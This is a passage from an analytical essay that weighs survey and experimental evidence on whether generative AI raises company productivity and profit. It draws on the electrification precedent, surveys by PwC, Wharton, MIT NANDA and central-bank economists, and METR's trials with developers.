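Electrification is the usual precedent for such a delay. McKinsey cites it, and the economic historian Paul David did much to make it famous. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes a period of about three decades in which American manufacturers' output grew less than 1% a year faster than their use of labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929, output grew more than 5% a year faster.

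Factories had used electric motors long before that, but mostly in group drive, where each motor turned a shaft that powered several machines. In the later system, unit drive, each machine had its own motor. Firms could then rearrange the machines, use single-storey buildings that didn't have to support heavy overhead shafts, and alter one department without stopping the whole factory.

Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and replacing them early would have been unprofitable. Electricity from power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, and new factories had to wait for the investment boom of the 1920s. Firms with AI face some similar obstacles, such as old software that still works, but they don't have to put up new buildings.

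The history supports the idea that rearranging work around a new technology can matter more than buying it, but it has some weaknesses as evidence that AI profits will follow. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of the productivity growth of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer, which suited the new factories. In Britain, which electrified quickly once it had a national grid, the same measure of manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937.

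The surge was also in productivity, and workers were earning far more by then, so factory owners' profits may not have risen as much. David and Wright do cite Japanese figures showing that weaving factories with electric motors were more profitable than those with steam or petroleum engines. But foreign competition had driven Japanese matches out of export markets, and two large companies were trying to take over the market at home. Small match factories survived by buying machines that ran on electric motors, though their owners' profits may not have increased at all.

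### Can a delay excuse everything?

One objection to the J-curve is that it can explain away any disappointing result, because a supporter can always say it's too early to tell. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), for example, calls delay the "definitive answer" to the question of where the returns are, and says the lag can last 20 to 30 years. But its own model has the value arriving within 24 to 42 months. A company with no returns after 42 months would have missed the model's forecast, yet its results would still be consistent with the longer lag.

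Other papers apply the J-curve to quite different patterns. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) interprets weak results from AI in software development as the bottom of the curve. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) finds a J-curve in American banks, but with the dip before adoption. Adopters' return on assets was 0.1 percentage points below other banks' before they first mentioned generative AI in their official filings, and 0.3 points above in the quarter when they did. The paper suggests that the banks had been paying for preparations. That's possible, but training and reorganisation would probably raise profits more gradually. Banks may simply be more likely to write about AI when business is going well.

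The delay explanation can be tested, however, if its supporters say how long the delay should last. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) models a firm's productivity gain as its eventual gain multiplied by a number that rises from zero to one with the years since adoption. Firms that adopted AI in 2023 should therefore be gaining more from it by now than similar firms that adopted it in 2025 and use it just as much. If they aren't, and still aren't a few years from now, the delay explanation will be hard to defend. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) offers some support for it from an older kind of AI, describing research on US manufacturers whose early losses turned into gains as they invested in data, training and new processes.

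Comparing firms by the year they adopted AI would also help to separate delay from competition. If the gains are delayed, AI adds more to profit the longer a firm has used it, whereas competition shrinks the extra profit as rivals catch up. Both could happen to the same firm, one after the other, so a single comparison wouldn't be enough.

If firms in the J-curve's dip have flat profits because they are retraining people and reorganising, the spending should show up in their payrolls, training budgets and consultants' invoices. McKinsey's results fit this explanation poorly. Outside the high performers, only a quarter of respondents reported a fundamental redesign. Some of the others may have paid for training or smaller changes, but the cost of a big reorganisation can't explain flat profits at most of these firms, because they haven't had one.

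## What other surveys of executives and workers found

In a large survey with a better sample than McKinsey's, AI seems to have done even less for companies. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed in four countries gave their answers between November 2025 and January 2026. They reported that 69% of firms used AI, but 89% had seen no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain across all firms was 0.29%, compared with the 1.4% they expected over the next three. (In the first version of their abstract, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that "over 80%" had seen no effect, and early press reports used that figure. The 89% comes from the March revision.)

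If 89% saw no effect, 11% saw one, compared with the 37% of McKinsey's respondents who reported a contribution to EBIT. Part of the difference arises because the 89% includes executives at firms that don't use AI. If none of them reported an effect, 11 of every 69 firms using AI did, or 16%. That is the fairer figure to compare with McKinsey's 37%, which probably covers only organisations that use AI.

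The question's wording probably explains more. Executives were asked how AI had "affected the volume of sales per employee in your business", and chose between a large gain (more than 5%), a small gain, no impact, a small loss and a large loss. Suppose AI lets the middling firm from the earlier examples cut two of its 500 jobs. That adds 0.12 to its EBIT of 10, before the cost of the AI, so its finance director should tell McKinsey that AI has contributed to profit. But sales per employee rise by only 0.4%. Over three years, ordinary swings in sales would hide a change that small, so the director would probably choose "no impact".

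Some savings don't affect sales per employee. If the firm uses AI to replace an outside translation agency, its costs fall while its sales and staff stay the same.

### Who answered, and how much each answer counts

The main reason to take this survey seriously is how the central banks find respondents. In the US and the UK, staff phone firms, confirm who the executive is and invite them to join an unpaid panel that reports regularly on sales and employment. The executives joined to talk about their business in general, so they are unlikely to have signed up out of enthusiasm for AI, whereas some of McKinsey's respondents may have taken part for that reason.

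In the UK panel, 64% of respondents are finance directors, who see the accounts and have little reason to exaggerate a technology project's benefits. Yotzov and colleagues found that chief executives use AI more than finance chiefs do.

"69% of firms" is a simplification, like "37% of companies" in coverage of McKinsey's survey. Yotzov and colleagues weighted the answers by employment in three of the four countries. If nine firms with ten workers each don't use AI and one firm with 910 workers does, only 10% of the firms use it, but the weighted figure is 91%. The 69% is therefore closer to the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

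Yotzov and colleagues weighted each country by its number of responses, which was about 2,500 each for the UK and Germany and about 1,000 for the US. Weighting by GDP, as McKinsey does, would leave the share reporting no effect at about 90% but raise the expected gain from 1.4% to about 2%. The gain would rise because the US accounts for roughly three-quarters of the four countries' combined GDP, and American executives expected 2.3%, compared with only 0.9% for German executives.

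### What executives expect next

Most executives didn't expect much from AI in the next three years either. Sixty per cent expected no effect on sales per employee, 25% expected a small gain and 12% a large one. To calculate an average, Yotzov and colleagues counted every small gain as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. The 12% who chose "large" therefore account for more than half of the expected average gain of 1.4%, so the average depends on what they meant by "large". If they meant 15% on average, the expected gain would be about 2.3%.

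The executives' record as forecasters is decent. In about 36,000 forecasts of the coming year's sales, firms that expected to grow ten percentage points faster than others grew about five points faster. But executives forecast sales regularly, and nobody has much practice at forecasting the effects of AI. UK executives raised their AI forecast from 1.5% to 1.9% in less than a year. The 1.4% forecast is almost five times the gain the executives reported for the previous three years.

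The small effects so far are less surprising given how little the executives used AI themselves. They averaged 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all. Suppose AI doubles someone's speed during those 1.5 hours, so that they get three hours of work done. That saves 1.5 hours out of what would have been a 41.5-hour week, or 3.6%. (The sum doesn't work for coding agents that run for hours while their user does something else, but finance directors probably run few of those.)

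### Chief executives in PwC's survey

The accounting firm PwC (2026) surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories in the autumn of 2025. Thirty per cent said AI had raised their company's revenue over the previous 12 months, and 26% said it had lowered costs. Twelve per cent reported both benefits, and 56% reported neither. AI had raised costs, according to 22%.

News outlets picked up the 56% figure but didn't always report it accurately. Search Engine Journal's headline, *56% Of CEOs Report No Revenue Gains From AI*, is wrong, because 70% didn't report higher revenue. The 56% are those who reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs.

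PwC didn't ask about profit directly, but its results on revenue and costs give a range. Forty-four per cent of chief executives reported at least one benefit. This includes 18% of all chief executives who had higher revenue without lower costs, and some or all of them may be among the 22% whose costs rose. So between 26% and 44% reported a benefit and no rise in costs. McKinsey's 37% falls within that range.

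The PwC and McKinsey results match less well when the size of the benefits is taken into account. PwC counted only changes of 2% or more, according to Search Engine Journal. The middling firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 90, so a 2% cut in costs saves 1.8, and AI then accounts for 1.8 / 11.8, or 15%, of its EBIT. A firm would need a margin of about 28% or more for the same cut to contribute less than 5% of EBIT. So a quarter of the chief executives PwC surveyed reported a saving that would easily pass McKinsey's 5% threshold at most firms. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, fewer than 20% of respondents at organisations using AI put its contribution that high.

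PwC may have happened to survey more successful companies. More likely, many chief executives ignored the 2% threshold, or applied it to the costs of one department. They may also be more optimistic than the people who work for them.

The threshold also means that some of the 56% must have benefited from AI. If the middling firm cuts its costs by 1%, its EBIT rises by 9%, but PwC still counts it among the companies with no benefit.

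PwC calls the 12% with both benefits the "vanguard" and recommends that others copy their "foundations", such as a clear plan for AI and a culture that supports it. Like McKinsey, PwC sells this kind of advice. The vanguard companies had also used AI more widely, with 44% applying it extensively to their products and services, compared with 17% of other companies. PwC adjusted its comparisons for industry, company size and location, while McKinsey reported simple percentages, but management quality is hard to adjust for.

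### Three-quarters, or four-fifths, with a positive return

Surveys from the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found much more positive results. *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) describes a 15-minute online survey of 801 decision-makers at American companies with at least 1,000 employees, conducted in the summer of 2025. Seventy-four per cent reported a positive return on investment from generative AI, and nearly half of those called it "significantly" positive.

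Return on investment is the net gain divided by the cost. A firm that spends 0.2 on AI and gains 0.25 has made a return of 25%, but its EBIT has risen by only 0.05. A large majority of firms can therefore have positive returns even if AI has only a small effect on their profits.

Respondents also had to judge the return "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership", not calculate it, so the answers partly measure what people in the company were saying about AI. A "significantly positive" return could mean clear financial returns or "major operational improvements", so a department that answers customers twice as fast could qualify without any change in profit.

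Korst and Puntoni stress that most companies now measure the return formally. But the most common measure, used by 47% of those measuring it, was employee engagement or productivity, with clicks and hours of use given as examples. Profits or losses from generative AI were tracked by 46% of 748 respondents, or 43% of all 801. Since 74% of all respondents reported a positive return, at least 31% did so at a company that, as far as they knew, didn't track AI's profits or losses.

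Senior respondents were more positive. Among vice-presidents and above, 81% reported a positive return and 45% a significantly positive one, compared with 69% and 27% of managers and directors. Senior people may know more about the finances, but they are also more likely to have chosen the AI tools and defended the budget. Positive returns were less common at large companies. Where revenue was $2 billion or more, 57% reported one, and a quarter thought it was too early to tell.

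The new edition of Wharton and GBK Collective's survey, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, published on 13 October 2026, found that 80% of leaders reported positive returns. It is a coincidence that this matches McKinsey's productivity figure. Only 28% called the returns "strongly positive", compared with 35% who called them "significantly positive" a year earlier. If the two labels mean about the same thing, more companies are getting some return from AI, but fewer consider it large. The change in label could also explain the drop.

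The top finding from Wharton and GBK Collective was that 35% of departments that measured AI by growth reported strong returns, compared with 13% of those that measured only efficiency. Growth may well be the better source of profit, since an hour saved is hard to turn into money. But the gap may also partly reflect which departments choose to measure growth, since those with a growing product have a reason to do so and a payroll department has no sales to count.

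Knowledge at Wharton describes its *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) as the first edition to compare leaders with junior and midlevel staff. Seventy-three per cent of leaders said workflows had changed significantly, compared with 58% of staff. Similarly, 78% of leaders said employees got adequate AI training, compared with 56% of staff. McKinsey relies mostly on senior people to say whether their organisation has redesigned its workflows, and the staff who do the work might report less redesign.

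### The 95% that supposedly failed

At the other extreme, *The GenAI Divide* claims that 95% of companies get nothing from generative AI. NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the report in 2025. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

The famous 95% failure figure concerns AI tools built for a specific task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had tried one in a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 95% who "failed" therefore include the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot, and a quarter of those that did run one succeeded. The report's own success rate for general chatbots such as ChatGPT was 40%.

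The sample is also tiny for such a firm claim, since 5% of 52 organisations is two or three. The report describes its figures as "directionally accurate", based on interviews rather than company accounts. People at AI conferences also aren't typical of business. NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommends something similar, tools that learn and act more independently. The 95% is weak evidence about how often AI makes money, and it isn't a reason to distrust McKinsey's much higher 37%.

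Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, reports a more recent and even lower figure from the consultancy Gartner, which found that only 3% of organisations said AI had met their targets for productivity and cost savings. The others may still have gained something, since a company that planned to cut costs by 20% and managed 5% would miss its target but still save money. Nine days after Moore's article, Hale (2026), in *'The progress is real'*, reported for the same website that Deloitte had found some firms finally seeing a return, though they still lacked insight into what worked.

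### One firm, five answers

Most of these results could come from the same companies. Suppose the middling firm saves 0.6 in staff costs by not replacing ten people who leave, and spends 0.2 on AI. A second firm, identical except that it turns only a quarter of the saved time into lower costs, saves 0.15 and also spends 0.2. Perfectly informed executives would answer as follows:

| Question | Firm that saves 0.6 | Firm that saves 0.15 |
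|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to EBIT? (McKinsey) | Yes, +0.4 | No, −0.05 |
| Did it contribute at least 5% of EBIT? (McKinsey) | No, 3.8% | No |
| Was the return positive? (Wharton) | Yes, 200% | No, −25% |
| Did revenue rise or costs fall by 2% or more? (PwC) | No, costs fell by 0.4% | No |
| Did sales per employee change? (Yotzov and colleagues) | Small gain, 2% | Small gain, 0.5% |

The first firm has tripled its money, but PwC would still count it among the companies without a benefit. The second is losing money on AI even though its sales per employee are rising.

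The wording can't explain everything, though. An executive at the first firm who answered Yotzov and colleagues carefully would report a small gain, but at most 11% of executives reported any change. That share would be much higher if most companies using AI resembled the first firm, as the Wharton results might suggest. Either the typical gain is smaller than the first firm's or the Wharton respondents are too optimistic, and probably both are true.

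Executives also have a reason to sound positive about AI when they speak to investors, because they want to support the share price. Fortune cites a Financial Times analysis that found 374 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mentioned AI on calls with investors between September 2024 and 2025, and most described its effects as entirely positive. Finance directors answering a central bank's survey don't have that incentive.

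### Korean workers saved time but didn't produce more

Surveys of workers can show what happens to the time AI saves, before it can become profit. The most useful is *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), by two economists at Korea's central bank. They surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025, using quotas and weights to match the workforce by occupation, age and gender, so their sample is far more typical of ordinary workers than McKinsey's.

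About 52% of workers had used generative AI for work at some point, and 37% had done so in the previous week. These recent users said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The average saving across all workers, including those who didn't use it, was 1.4%. Around half of the users had saved almost nothing, while a small group had saved more than 20%.

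Suh and Oh asked workers how AI had affected individual tasks, not just how much time it had saved them overall. Each worker picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation, such as coding or driving, and reported how AI had changed the weekly hours they spent on each. They also estimated their current output on each task, with their output before AI set at 100.

People who reported saving more time did not report producing more. The correlation between the two answers was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as "on-the-job leisure", doing the same work with less effort.

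If that's right, it explains a good part of the gap in McKinsey's survey. A worker who finishes the day's work by four o'clock and reads the news until five is more productive and would say so in the survey, but the employer still pays the same wages for the same output.

### Was it really leisure?

The correlation can't establish this by itself. A worker who becomes faster can either do the same work in less time or do more work in the same time. The more someone does of one, the less they can do of the other. In this invented group of nine workers, AI makes three of them 25% more productive per hour, and each uses the gain differently:

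| Workers | Time saved | Extra output | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between time saved and extra output in this group is exactly zero, yet average output has risen by more than 4%. Since output can rise this much even when the correlation is near zero, the average change in output is a much better measure of whether employers gained.

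The output figures are also noisy, because few people count what they produce and many will have given a round number. Such noise pulls any correlation towards zero, though it probably can't hide a strong one here. With 1,835 users, chance alone could shift the correlation by about 0.05. Even if only a third of the variation in each answer were real, the true correlation would be below about 0.2.

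More strangely, 36% of users said their output had fallen. Of these, 40% gave unfamiliarity with the tools as a reason. But it's hard to believe that more than a third of the people using AI at work produce less because of it and keep using it. Some may have misunderstood the question. Someone who used to write whole reports and now writes 80% of each, leaving the rest to AI, could easily answer 80 even though they finish the same number of reports.

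Suh and Oh have more direct evidence for leisure. They asked people how many hours they spent at work and how many of those hours they actually worked, leaving out breaks and idle time. AI raised the share of time at work that users spent not working by 1.3 percentage points. That supports their explanation, but 1.3 points is only about a third of the 3.8% saving. Users may have spent the rest on tasks that weren't on the list, or gone home earlier.

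Some of that time may be spent waiting for a slower step, such as a colleague's comments on a draft, rather than on leisure.

Job satisfaction fits the leisure explanation better. With output held constant, workers who had saved an extra 10% of their time reported a rise in satisfaction about 0.4 points larger, on a scale from −5 to +5. An extra 10% of output was associated with a difference of less than 0.1 points. People evidently like saving time, whether because they rest more or because they do less tedious work.

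Leisure plausibly explains some of the saved time, but the data don't show that it explains most of it. It is clearer that the saving was small. If Korean employers had turned every saved hour into output, output would have risen by about 1.4%. Few executives could detect a rise that small in three years of sales figures, which helps explain why so many told Yotzov and colleagues that they had seen no effect.

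### American workers

The saving seems to be similar in the US. Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American workers in November 2024. AI users reported saving 5.4% of their working hours, or about 1.4% across all workers. The overall figure was the same in Korea, where more people used AI but each user saved less. The savings have probably grown since both surveys, especially for programmers.

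In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues asked about 3,000 American employees the same questions they asked executives. The employees used generative AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, slightly more than the executives used AI. They were more positive than the executives about AI's effect on their employer's productivity over the previous three years. Both groups were judging a whole company, so the difference can't come from comparing a person with an organisation, as it can in McKinsey's survey. Employees may be assuming that what helps them must help the company. They may also have noticed improvements that don't show up in the company's accounts.

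The employees' and executives' forecasts differed more. The employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over the next three years, while American executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2%. The employees expected a productivity gain of 0.9%, and the American executives expected 2.3%. Executives seem to be planning to turn saved time into lower wage bills. Executives at UK firms expecting job cuts thought that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, so wage bills would take a while to fall.

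In surveys, business leaders also report using AI more often than workers do. Forty-six per cent of the decision-makers in Korst and Puntoni's 2025 survey used generative AI every day, compared with only 14% of workers in a PwC survey that year, which PwC cites in its report on chief executives. The two surveys cover different countries and kinds of company, but the wide gap suggests that leaders may overestimate how much AI their staff use.

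### Time lost to correcting AI

Estimates of time saved can also be too high because they leave out the work of fixing AI's mistakes. Suh and Oh found that, of 156 tasks that enough workers had reported on, AI saved time on 140 and added time to ten, including handling customer complaints. Their method should capture most of the time workers spend checking AI's output on their own tasks, but it may miss the time colleagues spend checking it.

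The best-known figures on that come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. In 2025 BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and researchers at Stanford University surveyed 1,150 full-time American employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort out the substance. Forty per cent had received some in the previous month. They spent almost two hours dealing with each instance, at an estimated cost of $186 a month per person affected.

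At the middling firm, 40% of 500 employees is 200 people, and $186 a month each comes to about $450,000 a year. That would offset three-quarters of the $600,000 that its AI users save.

This estimate is almost certainly too high. People sent each other bad reports and confusing slides long before AI, and the survey didn't measure how much time those used to waste. If half of the workslop replaced equally poor human work, the real loss would be half as big. Respondents were also guessing which documents came from AI, and someone who has just learned the word "workslop" may overcount it.

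Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, published a similar estimate in January 2026. In its survey, rework offset nearly 40% of the time that AI saved. Workday presents its own AI tools as a better way of working, so it too gains if people believe that companies are using AI badly.

Still, the estimate isn't absurd. It cuts the middling firm's saving from 0.6 to about 0.36, which still covers the AI bill of 0.2 if the firm can turn all of the saving into lower costs. If it can turn only half into lower costs, it saves about 0.18 and loses money on AI. We can't tell from tick-box answers whether McKinsey's respondents had already subtracted this kind of rework when they called themselves more productive.

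## What controlled experiments found

Survey figures on saved time depend on people guessing how long their work would have taken without AI. A controlled experiment replaces that guess with a measurement. Researchers randomly choose which workers, tasks or customers get AI, then compare the results with those of the group that doesn't. Random selection should make the groups about equally skilled, busy and keen on AI, so any difference too large to be luck must come from the AI. The group without AI, called the control group, shows what would have happened otherwise, which is the number missing from the earlier formula for AI's contribution to profit.

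A controlled experiment can still overstate productivity gains if it measures the wrong output. A programmer with AI may write twice as many lines of code to do the same job, and an experiment that counted lines would record a large gain.

### The early results

Most of the well-known studies date from before 2025. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarise four of them:

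| Who took part | Work | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 444 professionals with degrees | Writing | Time down by 0.83 standard deviations, quality up by 0.45 |
| 758 management consultants | Consulting tasks that suited AI | 12.2% more tasks, done 25.1% faster, with quality up more than 40% |
| 5,172 customer-support agents | Solving customers' problems | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| 4,867 software developers | Coding | 26% more tasks completed |

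A standard deviation measures how spread out people's results are. A gain of 0.45 standard deviations moves an average writer to a level that only about a third of writers without AI exceed. The customer-support study isn't strictly an experiment, because it relied on a company's rollout of the tool instead of random assignment.

Beginners tended to gain the most. The least skilled support agents solved 30% to 34% more problems per hour, while the most experienced hardly improved. Among the consultants, the weaker half gained about 43% and the stronger half 17%.

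These results are now out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that the abilities models need for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The support agents' 15% gain is therefore a poor guide to what the same people could gain today, and probably too low.

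### Sixteen developers who thought they were faster

The best evidence on whether people work as fast with AI as they feel they do comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years on the software projects used in the trial. The projects were open-source, so anyone could read the code and offer improvements. They were also old and large, averaging more than a million lines, with strict standards for new code.

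Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were listed in advance, developers couldn't look more productive by splitting one task into three. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at two hours each on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

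| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

In the raw data, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. After correcting for that, the slowdown was 19%. This estimate is rough because the study had so few developers, and the results are compatible with a slowdown of anywhere from 2% to 39%.

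Oddly, the developers had logged the working times themselves. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who knows that it took 119 minutes, and believes AI cut the time by 20%, must be imagining that it would otherwise have taken 119 / 0.8 = 149 minutes. The mistake is in the imagined number, which is the one that survey respondents also have to imagine. (The developers gave the 20% as one overall estimate at the end, so some may just have forgotten what they had logged.)

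They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but misjudged the difference AI made. The correlation between their forecast and actual times was about 0.6.

Becker and colleagues reviewed 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also spent slightly more time idle. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could easily be mistaken for taking less time.

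Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the rest, so inexperience with the tool doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. A more convincing explanation is that the developers knew their own code so well. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they were most familiar with, and they complained that AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over the years. Someone starting a small new project has no such knowledge, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI speeding that person up a lot.

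### Why the repeat went wrong

METR began a second trial, with newer tools, in August 2025. It had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report a different result from the first trial's. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more). Neither figure is clearly different from zero.

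METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

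A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. Across all ten, AI would save five of 20 hours, or 25%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only six tasks, and AI saves one of 12 hours, or about 8%.

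Task times were also hard to measure. Some developers did something unrelated while an AI agent worked on a task, so they couldn't easily say how long that task had taken them.

The 19% slowdown is therefore not reliable evidence about AI in late 2026. METR thinks developers were probably already getting more from AI by the start of the year, and the tools have kept improving. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, people spent eight hours trying to make an AI training script run faster with one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Everyone had AI, so the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with working by hand, but the 1.8-fold difference between the models shows how fast such results go out of date.

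The finding that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their own speed has held up better, mainly because nobody has properly retested it. When METR (2026) published a survey of technical workers in May, it knew of only one study that had measured both perceived and actual gains for the same people doing the same work, its own trial with 16 developers.

### Three times the speed, less than twice the value

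METR's survey of 349 programmers, researchers, academics and managers may help explain why even a real gain in speed might not be worth much to an employer. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

AI can increase the speed of a week's work by more than it increases the value. For example, a researcher might spend 20 hours on the main project, where AI doesn't help, and 20 hours using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 120 hours without AI instead of 40, so the researcher is three times as fast. But without AI, nobody would have built the dashboard, and the researcher would have spent all 40 hours on the main project. If the dashboard is worth the same as 36 hours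 of project work, the week is worth 56 hours of project work instead of 40, which is 1.4 times as much.

The value figures may also be too high. METR examined seven people who had answered "ten times" or more at least twice. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

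### What this does to the 80%

The 80% of McKinsey's respondents who said they felt more productive aren't evidence that 80% are more productive. Respondents reported only whether their productivity had improved, not by how much, and METR's developers, on average, misjudged even that. After weeks of practice, they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Most of the 80% are probably right that AI helps them, though how much it helps is a separate question. The sixteen specialists were working on code they knew very well, which is very different from summarizing a long contract for a finance director. Most experiments on writing and support work found real gains, and McKinsey's respondents were using much better tools than the participants in any of those studies had.

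The size of the gain matters more for profit. The Korean workers whom Suh and Oh surveyed reported saving 3.8% of their time, and American users reported 5.4%. If people overestimate the saving by even four or five percentage points, a far smaller error than METR found, hardly any of it is left to turn into profit.

### An office task in Argentina

In a newer experiment on office work, run in late 2025, Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem in an email from the boss. Participants had to study several sources of information, work out what had gone wrong and write a reply proposing a solution. The researchers randomly chose who got an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and they compared people with more and less education. They didn't rely on anyone's impression of how fast the work went.

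| Average score, in standard deviations | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less education | 0 | 1.24 |
| More education | 0.55 | 1.38 |

AI closed three-quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less education. Less educated people who used AI also did much better than more educated people who worked without it. Afterwards everyone answered questions about the problem without AI, and those who had used it did no worse than the others, so they hadn't just copied an answer they didn't understand.

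These gains are large, but the task was self-contained and needed no knowledge of any particular company. METR's trial was close to the opposite, because the developers contributed mostly private knowledge. The result also fits the pattern among support agents, where the least experienced gained most. But Cruces and colleagues also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the experienced ones gained and the beginners hardly did.

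A higher score doesn't by itself raise an employer's profit. A better reply to the boss does so if it leads to a better decision, or if the firm can give the job to someone who costs less. The experiment wasn't designed to test either possibility.

### When AI deals with the customer

Experiments on customers can come much closer to measuring a company's financial results. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomised trials that one of the world's largest cross-border online retailers ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Most of them assigned shoppers, up to tens of millions at a time, to either the existing site or a version with generative AI, with the same prices on both.

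Sales rose by up to 16.3% when shoppers could put questions to a chatbot before buying. Using AI to interpret searches and to write product descriptions raised sales by about 2% to 3%. Fang and colleagues couldn't detect an effect in advertising. They had less detailed data on two other uses, in which AI raised the retailer's success rate in disputes over reversed card payments by 15% and customers' satisfaction with translated live chats by 5.2%.

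The 16.3% is the effect of having a chatbot instead of nobody, because shoppers in the control group had no live help before a purchase. It is weak evidence of what would happen if a chatbot replaced human staff. AI added less in search, where the retailer already had decent software. A firm that already has good sales staff should expect a smaller effect than 16.3%.

These gains could reach revenue directly because nobody had to turn saved hours into money. When a shopper gets an answer at midnight and buys the shoes, the purchase is itself revenue. Most of the extra sales came from more shoppers buying, and the amount each buyer spent hardly changed. Product returns and customer ratings didn't get worse, so the AI doesn't seem to have led people to make purchases they regretted.

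For the middling firm from the earlier examples, a 2.5% rise in sales would add 2.5 to revenue. If each extra dollar of sales brings 60 cents of extra costs, as before, EBIT would rise by 1.0 before subtracting the cost of the AI. That's more than the 0.6 the firm would gain by turning every hour its staff save into lower costs.

Fang and colleagues estimate that the four AI uses that raised the retailer's sales had a combined value of roughly $5 per consumer a year. That figure measures shoppers' spending, not profit, and a marketplace that connects buyers with outside sellers normally keeps only part of what shoppers spend. If its share were 10%, it would get 50 cents per consumer. With 200 million consumers, that would still be $100 million a year before subtracting AI costs.

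The retailer's managers picked the uses they thought most promising, so the average use of AI in retail may well do worse. One of the researchers worked for the company at the time, and two consulted for it. That worries me less than usual because the assignment was random and the samples were large, but it could have affected which results they chose to pursue.

### Start-ups that learned where to use AI

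*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) is a roughly fair test of McKinsey's claim that companies profit from AI by redesigning workflows, though on very small companies. Kim, Kim and Koning studied 515 start-ups on a training programme run by the business school INSEAD to find out whether firms fail to gain from AI because they don't know where in the business to use it.

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes an experiment in which every start-up got access to leading AI models and technical training. The control group's workshops covered ordinary lessons in entrepreneurship, while the other group's covered companies that had reorganised their work around AI. At one of these companies, clerks used to chase and record customers' payments in eight steps, carrying the work from one program to another.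 The company then automated the whole sequence and left people to deal with the exceptions.

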